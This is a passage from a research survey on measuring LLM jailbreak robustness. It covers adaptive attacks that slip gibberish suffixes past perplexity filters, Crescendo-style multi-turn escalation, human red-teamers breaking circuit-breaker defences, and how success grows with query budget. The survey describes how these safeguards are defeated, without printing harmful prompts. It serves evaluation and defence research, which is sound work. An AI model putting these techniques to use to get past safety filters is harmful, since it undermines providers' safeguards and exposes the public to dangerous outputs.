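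Counting token pairs has some advantages over computing perplexity with a language model. The score is the same whichever model is under attack, it takes only a table lookup, and a person can see which pairs raised it. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse, because many ordinary sequences of three or more tokens never occur even in a trillion tokens of text.

### What happened when the attacks adapted

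Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. Three of the attacks were GCG, PAIR and Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search. The other two were designed to produce more natural text. AutoDAN has a language model rewrite a population of prompts and keeps the best, while BEAST builds a suffix from tokens that the target model predicts are likely to come next.

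They first applied the filter to the unmodified attacks. Then they adapted each attack, mostly by discarding candidates that failed the filter during the search. The adapted random search also chose its changes from the 100,000 most common pairs.

| Average success rate (%) | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
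| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The adapted attacks regained most of the success that the original attacks had lost to the filter. A tester who tried only the original attacks would have concluded that the filter had solved the problem of gibberish attacks.

The adapted suffixes still aren't readable. In the attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the random search's median pair perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold. These suffixes are jumbles of mostly common words that a person would spot at once. They can pass because the filter rejects only wildly improbable text, and text can meet that standard without reading like something a user would write.

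Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searches over tokens beat attacks designed to be fluent, even under a limit on perplexity. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fluent attacks. Random search also relies on its handwritten template, so the 82% isn't due to the suffix alone. PAIR had only three rounds of revision and used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, to write its prompts. A stronger model with more rounds might do much better. GCG, which uses no template, led AutoDAN by much less, 24% to 19%.

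A provider could make the filter stricter by lowering its threshold. When the filter let through only 95% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. But the filter would then also block people who have done nothing wrong, and some groups more than others. Even at the lenient threshold, it rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. It rejected the translations because of their language, not because they were harmful, so it would presumably reject harmless Finnish at least as often.

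### How a better attack overturned the 2024 result

An earlier version of this research, the 2024 workshop talk *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, was more reassuring. It reported difficulty getting even the most effective attacks, "when thoroughly adapted", to succeed more than 40% of the time against safety-tuned models. This seemed to show that models in a realistic chat were harder to attack than people had believed.

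Boreiko and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that the first adapted attacks were weaker. After talking to the designers of random search, they settled on a better adaptation, which averaged 82%. It reached 63% even on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the most resistant Llama model in the study.

They also tested the kind of filter that Jain and colleagues had found hard to evade, which uses the target model's own perplexity. On 50 requests to Llama 2, random search succeeded 62% of the time against this filter, the same rate as against the filter based on pairs, but it needed about four and a half times as much computation. Weak searches therefore explain much of the low success rates of 2023 and 2024, and the 82% may not be the limit either.

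### Prompts that really are readable

Some jailbreaks need no adapting to get past a perplexity filter, because people wrote them in ordinary language. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such jailbreaks from Reddit, GitHub, Discord and other sources, including role-play scenes and hypothetical scenarios. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds.

A prompt that got past the filter could still be refused by the model. With no defence in place, four of the six open models refused all 100 prompts, while the other two complied with 24 and 56. These were publicly circulating prompts that nobody had tuned to the models, so the refusals are little evidence of how the models would hold up against a more determined attacker.

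Automated searches can also produce more natural text than GCG does. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes suffixes with perplexity 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than GCG's, overlapping the range for ordinary instructions. It concludes that perplexity filters tuned to catch GCG are not enough by themselves. The suffixes' low perplexity gave them no advantage against Llama Guard 3, a model that judges whether the reply is harmful, because a natural-looking prompt does not disguise a harmful reply.

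In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that many successful prompt injections looked like routine notices, such as a company policy on rescheduling meetings. A filter that judges the meaning of the input could not flag them without also flagging many harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend human testers and prompt-writing language models over gradient attacks.

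### Does gibberish still work on recent models?

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says that the latest models have better defences against GCG suffixes. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 partly support this, but the results depend heavily on the search used to find the suffixes.

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against three open models of different sizes and used GPT-4o to judge the results. On a standard set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded 63% of the time against a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 40% against a Llama model with one billion, and 4% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On harmful coding requests, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12%.

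Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, because larger models may be harder to search. The models also differ in their makers and training, so size may not be the cause. To save computation, the researchers ran 200 steps with 100 candidates each. That is 20,000 model runs, less than a tenth of the 256,000 in the original GCG experiments, so a longer search might have found more attacks.

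*Claudini* (2026) shows how much an attack can gain from a better search algorithm. AI agents, including Claude Code, started from more than 30 published attack algorithms and wrote and tested new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm got it to pass 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods.

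The other target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is an open model trained to resist prompt injection. The new algorithms made it write a fixed word instead of following the user's instruction in all 50 tests, while the best tuned version of an existing method succeeded 82% of the time. Making a model write one word is much easier than extracting dangerous instructions. Every attack in this work also needed the target's weights.

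Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute also found random-looking text that got harmful biology questions past the filters guarding two closed products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). The text only got past the filters, so the researchers added a jailbreak that a person had found to overcome the models' own refusals. The search for the text also triggered so many warnings that a provider would probably have banned an ordinary account. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that this attack only slightly reduces the model's ability to answer well, so a provider can't rely on the random-looking text to make the answers worse.

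These experiments show that gibberish could still defeat specialised filters and hardened open models in 2026, so a low success rate for standard GCG is weak evidence that a model resists gibberish in general. None of the experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### What a gibberish success shows about misuse

Anyone can paste a gibberish string once someone has found it, but if the string is published, the provider can easily stop it by blocking that exact text, adding a perplexity filter or training the next model on it. Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made suffixes and templates are of limited value to attackers because developers are likely to patch them in newer models. But patching one string doesn't stop an attacker who can run the search again.

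Readable jailbreaks are harder to block, because attackers can reword them and a strict filter would also stop innocent users. They also require no technical skill. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites Shen and colleagues' catalogue of role-play and other jailbreaks that ordinary users wrote without access to gradients. A provider that has blocked every gibberish attack has therefore not blocked the methods that most people would try.

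When a readable prompt breaks a model, the result also applies to an attacker who may write anything, because that attacker could use the same prompt. A successful attack with gibberish doesn't establish whether someone limited to readable text could break the model.

### What it shows about the model

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes GCG suffixes as "unlike anything a user would send". A model's response to such a string may be nearly irrelevant to the question of how the model usually behaves with its users.

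Testing with gibberish attacks can even rank models in the wrong order. In the experiments by Boreiko and colleagues, GCG without a filter succeeded 36% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and only 10% against the newer Llama 3.1. The adapted random search reversed the ranking, succeeding 63% of the time against Llama 2 and 96% against Llama 3.1. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta had trained the newer model against gibberish. If so, a lower GCG score would partly measure how well the model had learned to resist strange text, and a tester who used only GCG would have picked the wrong model as safer.

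The same can happen when testers evaluate a defence. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. GCG suffixes stop working when a few characters change, and in published tests SmoothLLM could reduce GCG's success rate to below 1%. Pratap and colleagues tried it on their 100 readable jailbreaks, which still make sense after a few characters change. The average success rate rose from 13% without the defence to 15% with it, and on Microsoft's Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 38%.

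Gibberish attacks are still worth studying because models that work as agents read a great deal that no person wrote for them, including program logs, compressed code and web pages with broken formatting. An attack planted there doesn't need to look natural, since the user may never see it. The attacks on Meta-SecAlign were of this kind. Deliberate gibberish is therefore a realistic threat to agents. This doesn't show that accidental noise would set off the same behaviour, and a string that takes a long search to find is unlikely to turn up by chance.

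Gibberish attacks can also reveal how shallow refusal training is. As *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) notes, starting the model's reply with a few words of agreement often produces a jailbreak, and GCG exploits the same weakness. Whether or not the attack string is readable, a model that gives dangerous instructions once its reply opens with agreement has learned to open with a refusal more than to withhold the content.

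Some evidence suggests that the strings act on the model's usual mechanism for refusing requests. Ball (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request. Suffixes that pushed activity further away from this direction were more likely to work on other requests and other models. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a much weaker predictor of whether a suffix that worked on one would work on the other.

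Text that looks like noise to a person may also carry meaning for a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for garbled versions of ordinary passages that models could still understand. Models answering questions about the garbled passages kept 82% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 62% on another. Some gibberish attacks may therefore be garbled versions of instructions that a person could have written plainly.

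A red team can test whether this matters by looking for a readable prompt with the same effect as the unreadable one. If it finds one, the weakness also matters for ordinary users. If it doesn't, the weakness may be confined to strange inputs, or the team may not have searched well enough, as happened with the adapted attacks of 2023 and 2024.

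## What does a conversation reveal that a single prompt does not?

Most of the attacks described so far put everything into one message. PAIR and TAP send many messages, but each one starts a fresh conversation, so the target never sees the earlier attempts. A chat user can also stay in the same conversation, read the reply and write again.

If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the user's messages and A₁ and A₂ are the model's first two replies, the third reply is

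A₃ = LLM(P₁, A₁, P₂, A₂, P₃).

An attacker limited to one message controls only the first prompt, P₁. Anyone who can continue the conversation could also stop after the first message, so extra turns cannot lower the worst harm an attacker can cause. *SEMA*, which describes a way to train conversational attackers, accordingly calls single-turn attacks a special case of multi-turn ones. However, the set of multi-turn attacks is harder to search because there are many more paths to explore and a conversation can drift from the attacker's original aim.

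Several turns give an attacker at least four advantages:

- more attempts at the same request;
- feedback, since a refusal often reveals what the model objected to;
- the model's own replies, which the attacker can quote and build on;
- the chance to spread a harmful aim over messages that each look harmless.

PAIR and TAP already provide the first two advantages without a conversation, so a comparison between "one turn" and "five turns" may measure any of the four.

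### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan developed the best-known conversational attack, Crescendo, at Microsoft and described it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker opens with a general question about the subject, then asks for slightly more at each turn, referring to what the model has just written. Russinovich and colleagues think this works because models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially their own. Because the model supplies the sensitive details, the user's messages can stay innocuous, and a filter that checks only those messages has little to detect.

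The researchers first tried Crescendo by hand on ten tasks and seven chat systems or models, with up to four attempts per task. It failed in only one of the 70 combinations. The tasks ranged from a drug recipe to a profane rant, so not every success was dangerous. In two cases, the attack triggered an output filter in Google's Gemini app, and the researchers confirmed the success through a programming interface without the filter.

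Crescendo attackers can also backtrack. When the model refuses, they edit the message and send it again, which removes the refusal from the conversation. The number of backtracks allowed varies between experiments. *PsychoPass* (2026) allowed eight turns and two backtracks, while *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) allowed ten turns and ten backtracks. In the second experiment, an automated scorer counted 54.2% of attacks as successful against a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. The scorer's results didn't always match the researchers' own definition of success.

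### People against four defences

By 2024, automated attacks were reported to have success rates near zero against several new defences, but almost all of these attacks used a single turn. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how experienced red-teamers at the company Scale AI attacked four of these defences through a chat interface. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B, and the testers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

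Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only part of the answer, a second started over. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third tried. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Success rate (%) | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
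|---|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| LAT (training against attacks on internal activity) | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| DERTA (training to refuse partway through an answer) | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
| Cygnet (circuit breakers, closed model) | 70.4 | 0 | 0 |

The human testers beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the first three defences. The zeros for Cygnet come from its developers' paper, which may have used different instructions to the model, so that row is not a direct comparison. Still, Cygnet ranked above RR in the automated results, but the human testers broke Cygnet more often than RR.

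The testers needed more than one turn for 91.6% of their successes. Li and colleagues published 537 of the conversations, without the model's replies, and other researchers have reused them.

### Why the result isn't about turns alone

It would be easy to read the table as a measurement of what conversation adds. But the two sides differed in several other ways:

- One side consisted of skilled people and the other of programs at their default settings.
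- Up to three people worked on each request, and a limit on working time is hard to compare with a limit on computation.
- The human testers could choose among three settings for how random the model's replies were.
- Two of the automated attacks used gradients, which the human testers did not have.
- A human success had to satisfy the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o, while an automated one needed only GPT-4o and one reviewer.

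Some of these differences favoured the programs. For instance, the stricter scoring probably made the human rate look lower than it was. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

The 91.6% figure is also inconclusive, because the testers could write as many messages as they liked and had no reason to be brief. Some of those successes might have been possible in one message. A cleaner experiment would give the same people the same time and randomly restrict half of their attempts to one message per conversation. Li and colleagues suggest restricting testers to a single turn as future work.

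The testers' comments also show that earlier turns in a conversation can make an attack harder. RR produced gibberish when it detected harmful content, and after one such reply the rest of the conversation was useless. LAT was hard to bring back to a topic once it had refused.

### Attempts to isolate the effect of turns

Some later comparisons have the same problem. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success within five turns and 35% in one, but the five-turn attacker also had more attempts and more feedback. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacker for conversations of up to five turns, with a larger reward for succeeding early. Against all four targets, the median success came on the first turn, so at least half of the successes against each target didn't depend on a conversation.

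In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) built a set of jailbreaks that testers could enter either as one message or over several turns, with the same content in both forms. The two forms had different success rates, and a defence against one didn't necessarily work against the other.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared one-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful aims. Its collection contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. The conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the harm categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. Feedback during the conversation cannot explain the gap, because the scripts were fixed in advance and the attacker couldn't react to refusals.

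The way the prompts were made might explain the improvement, though. A different model wrote the single prompts, while Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained their own generators on conversations that worked and kept the successful ones. Picking the categories where single prompts did worst also tends to exaggerate the improvement. The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the number of turns. On one target, a version of DeepSeek, one judge counted 83% of the conversations as successful and another counted 27%.

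### Changing one part of an attack at a time

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided conversational attacks into five parts: the judge, the overall strategy, the method of writing messages, the method of revising failed messages, and the rules for when to continue, retry or start again. They could then swap one part while holding the rest fixed.

They began with the conditions around the attacks. Five published attacks tried 159 HarmBench requests, first with budgets based on their original papers and up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then all of them got the same tight budget of ten exchanges, with no fresh starts. Zhang and colleagues also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule under which three judges had to agree. These are the results against OpenAI's GPT-5:

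| Success rate (%) | Original budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Tight budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

On one target, Crescendo came last under the original conditions and second under equal ones. On the other three, it came first under equal conditions. Most of Chain of Attack's lead came from its larger budget and lenient judge, while Foot-In-The-Door's high score came almost entirely from its judge.

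Zhang and colleagues then started from Crescendo and replaced its parts with those of the other attacks. Changing how the messages were written made the most difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming base each message on the conversation so far, whereas the other three attacks plan their messages beforehand. This suggests that reacting to the model's replies helps, although the attacks differ in other ways too. Combining Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying produced an attack that beat both originals on 19 of 21 targets.

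Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reached a compatible result. In their experiments, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the harmful aim across turns than on matched increases in conversation length or the number of queries. Persistence alone is therefore a poor substitute for a planned conversation. However, MT-JailBench compares conversational attacks only with each other, so it cannot show how much more effective they are than a single message.

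### Putting a conversation into one message

Another way to test whether the turns matter is to remove them. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined the user's messages from each of the 537 conversations by Li and colleagues' testers into a single prompt. They used three list-like formats and left out the model's intermediate replies.

| Success rate (%) | Original conversation | Three single-prompt formats | Best of the three |
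|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 68.2 to 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2 to 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 59.2 to 63.1 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 86.8 to 88.8 | 95.9 |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where single prompts beat the conversations by up to 17.5 points. But that column gives the single prompts three attempts and the conversation one. When each format is compared separately, the single prompt did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. Even so, these attacks kept much of their power without any exchange.

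The conversations were also at a disadvantage because the testers had written their follow-up messages in response to other models, and nobody adapted them to the new ones. Some tactics seemed to need a real exchange, such as telling the model to carry on from its own refusal. Llama Guard 3 also caught more of the single prompts, letting through 57% to 59% of them, depending on the format, compared with 66% of the original conversations.

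### The effective horizon

Ha and colleagues' prompts could still include everything the attacker had written. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, asked how many of its messages an attack needs once somebody has found it. They deleted messages from the start of the attack, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, and let the target write new replies.

Suppose the attacker's messages are q₁ … q_j, and the attack reached a score of v_j. Let ṽ_{j,k} be the score when the attacker sends only the last k messages. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original score:

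H(q₁ … q_j) = min { k : ṽ_{j,k} ≥ v_j − ε },

where ε is the loss of score that the researchers will tolerate. Dividing H by j gives the share of the messages that the attack still needs.

In one example with ε = 0, a five-turn attack reached the top score of 5. The fifth message alone scores 2, the fourth and fifth together score 4, and the last three together score 5. The effective horizon is therefore 3, and the share is 3/5, or 0.6. The first two messages weren't needed to repeat the attack.

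Across 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B, the average share of messages needed was 0.51, or about two and a half out of five. For two-turn attacks, the average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for another attack, TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a share of 0.5 or 1, so these averages imply that the last message was enough by itself in about 54% of X-Teaming's two-turn attacks and 64% of TROJail's.

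The true horizons may be somewhat longer, because the definition keeps the shortest version that succeeds, and a short version sometimes succeeds by luck since a model's replies vary. Wei and colleagues suggest that repeating the replays could make the estimates more reliable.

Unnecessary conversation history can also hinder the attacker. In one experiment, when a five-turn attack failed, the attacker got five more turns. Continuing the conversation raised X-Teaming's success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six targets. Returning to the highest-scoring turn and keeping only the messages needed to recover that score raised it by 17.4 points. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, the final success rate was 22.0% with the first method and 33.9% with the second.

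### Conversations of a hundred messages

Most of these experiments stop after five or ten turns, but people can talk to a chatbot for hours. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) followed three open models for up to 51 replies. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful request, and Llama Guard labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

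The share of safe replies was 85% to 100% at the first reply, 38% to 61% at the sixth, and 15% to 44% at the fifty-first. Each figure counts only the replies at that point in the conversation, so the decline isn't merely the result of the attacker having had more attempts. The simulated user's messages became milder while the model's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis infer that the earlier exchanges were affecting the later replies.

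Salmani and Lewis's evidence is preliminary. They used only two harmful requests and one judge, a version of Llama Guard, and a message it labelled safe could still have served the harmful aim indirectly. When Song and colleagues compared another version of Llama Guard with human judgments, it wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies from one of their models. Salmani and Lewis also didn't test whether a long, harmless conversation would have weakened the models in the same way.

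### What single-turn tests miss

A one-message test of a chat product assumes an attacker weaker than an ordinary customer, so passing it is little evidence that the product is hard to misuse. Similarly, a filter that checks each message separately can miss an aim that is visible only across the whole conversation. Even a filter that reads the whole conversation can miss the aim if the attacker splits the requests between accounts.

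An attack that succeeds over a long conversation may also be usable by people who would not spend half an hour on it. If the last message works by itself, or if the whole exchange fits into one prompt, the person who found it can pass it on to others without skill or patience. A red team should therefore try to shorten any successful conversation before judging how serious the attack is.

Shortening the conversation also helps show what it revealed about the model. If the final message is enough, the model was already disposed to answer it, and the earlier turns only helped the attacker find the right words. A good enough search over single messages could have found the same weakness. If the attack fails without the earlier exchange, the harmful behaviour depends on the history, and testing the final message alone would miss it. The decline that Salmani and Lewis measured may depend on the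 history in this way. It could also affect people who aren't attacking the model, such as someone in distress who returns to the same subject for weeks, but their simulated user was deliberately adversarial.

Some turns may be needed to find an attack but not to repeat it. Wei and colleagues tested this indirectly by training attackers with less reward for messages before the effective horizon. Reducing this reward improved the attackers in all nine comparisons, but removing it completely made them worse in four. The early messages apparently helped, perhaps by drawing out replies that showed the attacker what to ask next. Replaying short versions of known attacks is thus an efficient way to check whether a developer has fixed them, but a team looking for new attacks may still need the full conversation.

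## How do budget, skill and knowledge of the defence change the result?

Unequal numbers of attempts also distort comparisons other than those between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers usually test one prompt after GCG finishes its search, whereas every prompt PAIR tries during its search can count as a success.

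### Success within a fixed number of queries

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give every attack the same number of target calls, meaning responses it may draw from the model under attack. Let sᵢ(B) be 1 if at least one of the first B responses to request *i* is a success, and 0 if none is. For *n* requests, the success rate within B calls is

ASR@B = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ(B).

The attack budget was measured in calls to the target model because every black-box attack needs them, anyone can count them, and providers restrict them through rate limits and account bans. Calls to the attacker's own helper models were counted separately.

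He and colleagues ran 11 published attacks on 200 harmful requests. One of the attacks was Best-of-N, which randomly changes the letters and capitalisation of a request and keeps sending new versions until one works. These are its results and TAP's against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Success rate (%) | 5 target calls | 100 target calls |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 60.5 | 91.5 |
| Best-of-N | 43.5 | 96.0 |

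A tester would conclude that TAP is the stronger attack with five calls but the weaker one with 100. The gap at 100 calls is only nine requests out of 200, so it could be partly chance. The reversal also depends on the target, since TAP still led by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 calls against GPT-4o.

Counting only calls to the target model can understate how many model calls an attack needs. In ReNeLLM, a helper model rewrites the request and places it inside an invented scenario. This attack succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average across five models and needed about four target calls per request, but it also called the helper model many times.

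### Two models with the same low-budget score

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of complying with any given harmful request on each try. The chance of at least one success in B independent tries is 1 − 0.97ᴮ. A second model has a 6% chance of complying on each try for half of the requests and never complies with the other half, so its chance of at least one success, averaged over all requests, is ½ · (1 − 0.94ᴮ).

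| Tries per request | Every request yields at 3% | Half yield at 6%, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 13% |
| 100 | 95% | 50% |

With 200 requests and five tries each, a tester would expect about 28 successes from the first model and 27 from the second, a difference too small to tell them apart. Beyer and colleagues calculate that even 75 successes out of 150 leave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 58%. Yet a persistent attacker would succeed on almost all the requests with the first model and only half with the second.

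The tester could tell the models apart by trying each request many times and counting the successes for each one. After 100 tries, most requests to the first model would have succeeded a few times. For the second model, half would have succeeded about six times and half not at all. A request that never succeeds in 100 tries may still be unsafe. If its true probability of success is one in a thousand, it has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 times.

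### How success grows on real models

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured success over up to 10,000 tries on each of 159 requests, and manually reviewed every response that the automated judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when they sent each one once, unchanged. Best-of-N raised this to 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, 100 tries per request cost about $9 in total and succeeded on 50% of the requests.

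When Hughes and colleagues resent a prompt that had succeeded, it worked only about 20% of the time, so these attacks did not find a reliable way to switch off refusals. Random changes still helped. Within 500 tries on three models, they succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as resending the unchanged request did.

The measured success rates roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR@N) = a · N⁻ᵇ,

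where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Using only the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues could predict the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were too low for models that ended with high success rates.

Such curves assume that the tries differ from one another. If an attacker sends one fixed prompt to a model that always chooses the most likely next word, a hundred tries all produce the same answer. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that the tries differed.

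Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the curve by differences between requests. They assume that each request has its own fixed probability of success per try, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If *n* tries per request have already given a success rate of ASR@n, the forecast for a larger number N is

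ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

The number α describes how quickly the share of requests on which every attack has failed shrinks as the attacker makes more tries. Suppose that share is 40% after 100 tries and α is 0.4. The forecast is that it will fall to 0.4 × (1/10)^0.4, or about 16%, after 1,000 tries, so the success rate rises from 60% to 84%.

This method used 100 tries to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability, had an average error of 12.04 points because it treats every request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate at 1,000 tries was 92.6%. The simpler method predicted 77.2%, and Feng and colleagues' method predicted 89.4%.

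Neither formula allows for the second model in the worked example, though. A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, and the power law also approaches 100% as N grows. Both forecasts would be wrong for a model that refused half of the requests however many times they were tried. A good fit up to 1,000 or 10,000 tries therefore doesn't prove that every request would eventually succeed.

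Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In experiments on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent kept rising as the number of tries grew. Biroli proposed a different statistical model, in which the difficulty of requests follows a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. Fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Most of these experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights, but a check that changed letters in the prompt gave a similar pattern.

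Halder and colleagues reported that the curve eventually turns exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve depends on that one request, and the chance that every attempt at it has failed shrinks by the same factor with each try. A larger test set would delay this change, so the change depends more on the test than on the model.

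Biroli's model also implies that which defence is better depends on the attacker's budget. Of two target models with the same average difficulty, the one whose requests vary more in difficulty does worse against an attacker with few tries, because some requests are easy. It does better against an attacker with very many tries, because a few requests are extremely hard.

### More tries also mean more mistakes by the judge

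Suppose a judge wrongly counts one in a hundred harmless responses as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. Attacks on a model that never gives harmful help would then appear to succeed 1% of the time with one try and 63% of the time with a hundred. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking flagged responses by hand for this reason, especially when an attack makes many attempts.

The error can be much larger than one in a hundred. Biroli had people audit 500 responses from a small Qwen model without telling them how the judges had labelled each one. Only 14% of the responses that the judge Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a judge from HarmBench. Biroli and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 as the judge in their comparison of 11 attacks, so some of the successes at 100 calls may be responses that it wrongly flagged.

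### Skill can replace queries

A skilled attacker may need only a few tries. CodeAttack, a set of eight handwritten templates, disguises a harmful request as a programming task. In tests by He and colleagues, one template succeeded on the first try for 62% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. PAIR and Best-of-N needed more than ten tries to overtake it.

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, asked how well a person without expertise could do by choosing among 70 known jailbreaks. They used a bandit algorithm, named after gamblers choosing between slot machines:

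1. Give every jailbreak the same weight.
2. Pick a jailbreak at random, favouring those with more weight, and apply it to the next harmful request.
3. Have a judge decide whether the response is harmful.
4. Adjust the weight of the jailbreak according to the result, and go on to the next request.

After this practice, the attacker uses the learned weights on new requests. The best version averaged 97% success across 15 open models. Trying every jailbreak on every practice request would take about 70 times as many queries.

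Shukla and colleagues also had a language model rewrite simple requests in technical language. Complex requests succeeded 11% more often on average, even without a jailbreak. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the jargon, although someone who can't understand the answer may still struggle to use it.

"Non-expert" is used narrowly here, since the attacker still has to run a program and a judge, and the practice set contained 9,036 harmful requests. Sending that many to a closed product would probably get the account banned. Nobody monitors use of an open model, but the attacker could retrain that model instead.

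Results also depend on the tester's skill. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. With a system message in place, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the template and numerical precision. On Llama 2, mishandling a single space character in GCG's target phrase cut its success by 28%. An attack may therefore fail because of a mistake in the tester's code.

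### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The adapted attacks on perplexity filters recovered most of the success that the original attacks had lost. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that the same happens with many kinds of defence. They attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

Researchers had usually tested these defences by either replaying a static test set, a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or running a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues instead chose the method they thought most likely to work and tuned it.

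The attack on most of the prompt-injection defences was an evolutionary search that works much like TAP. It ran for up to 800 queries, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing new injections based on a varied selection of earlier attempts and their scores.

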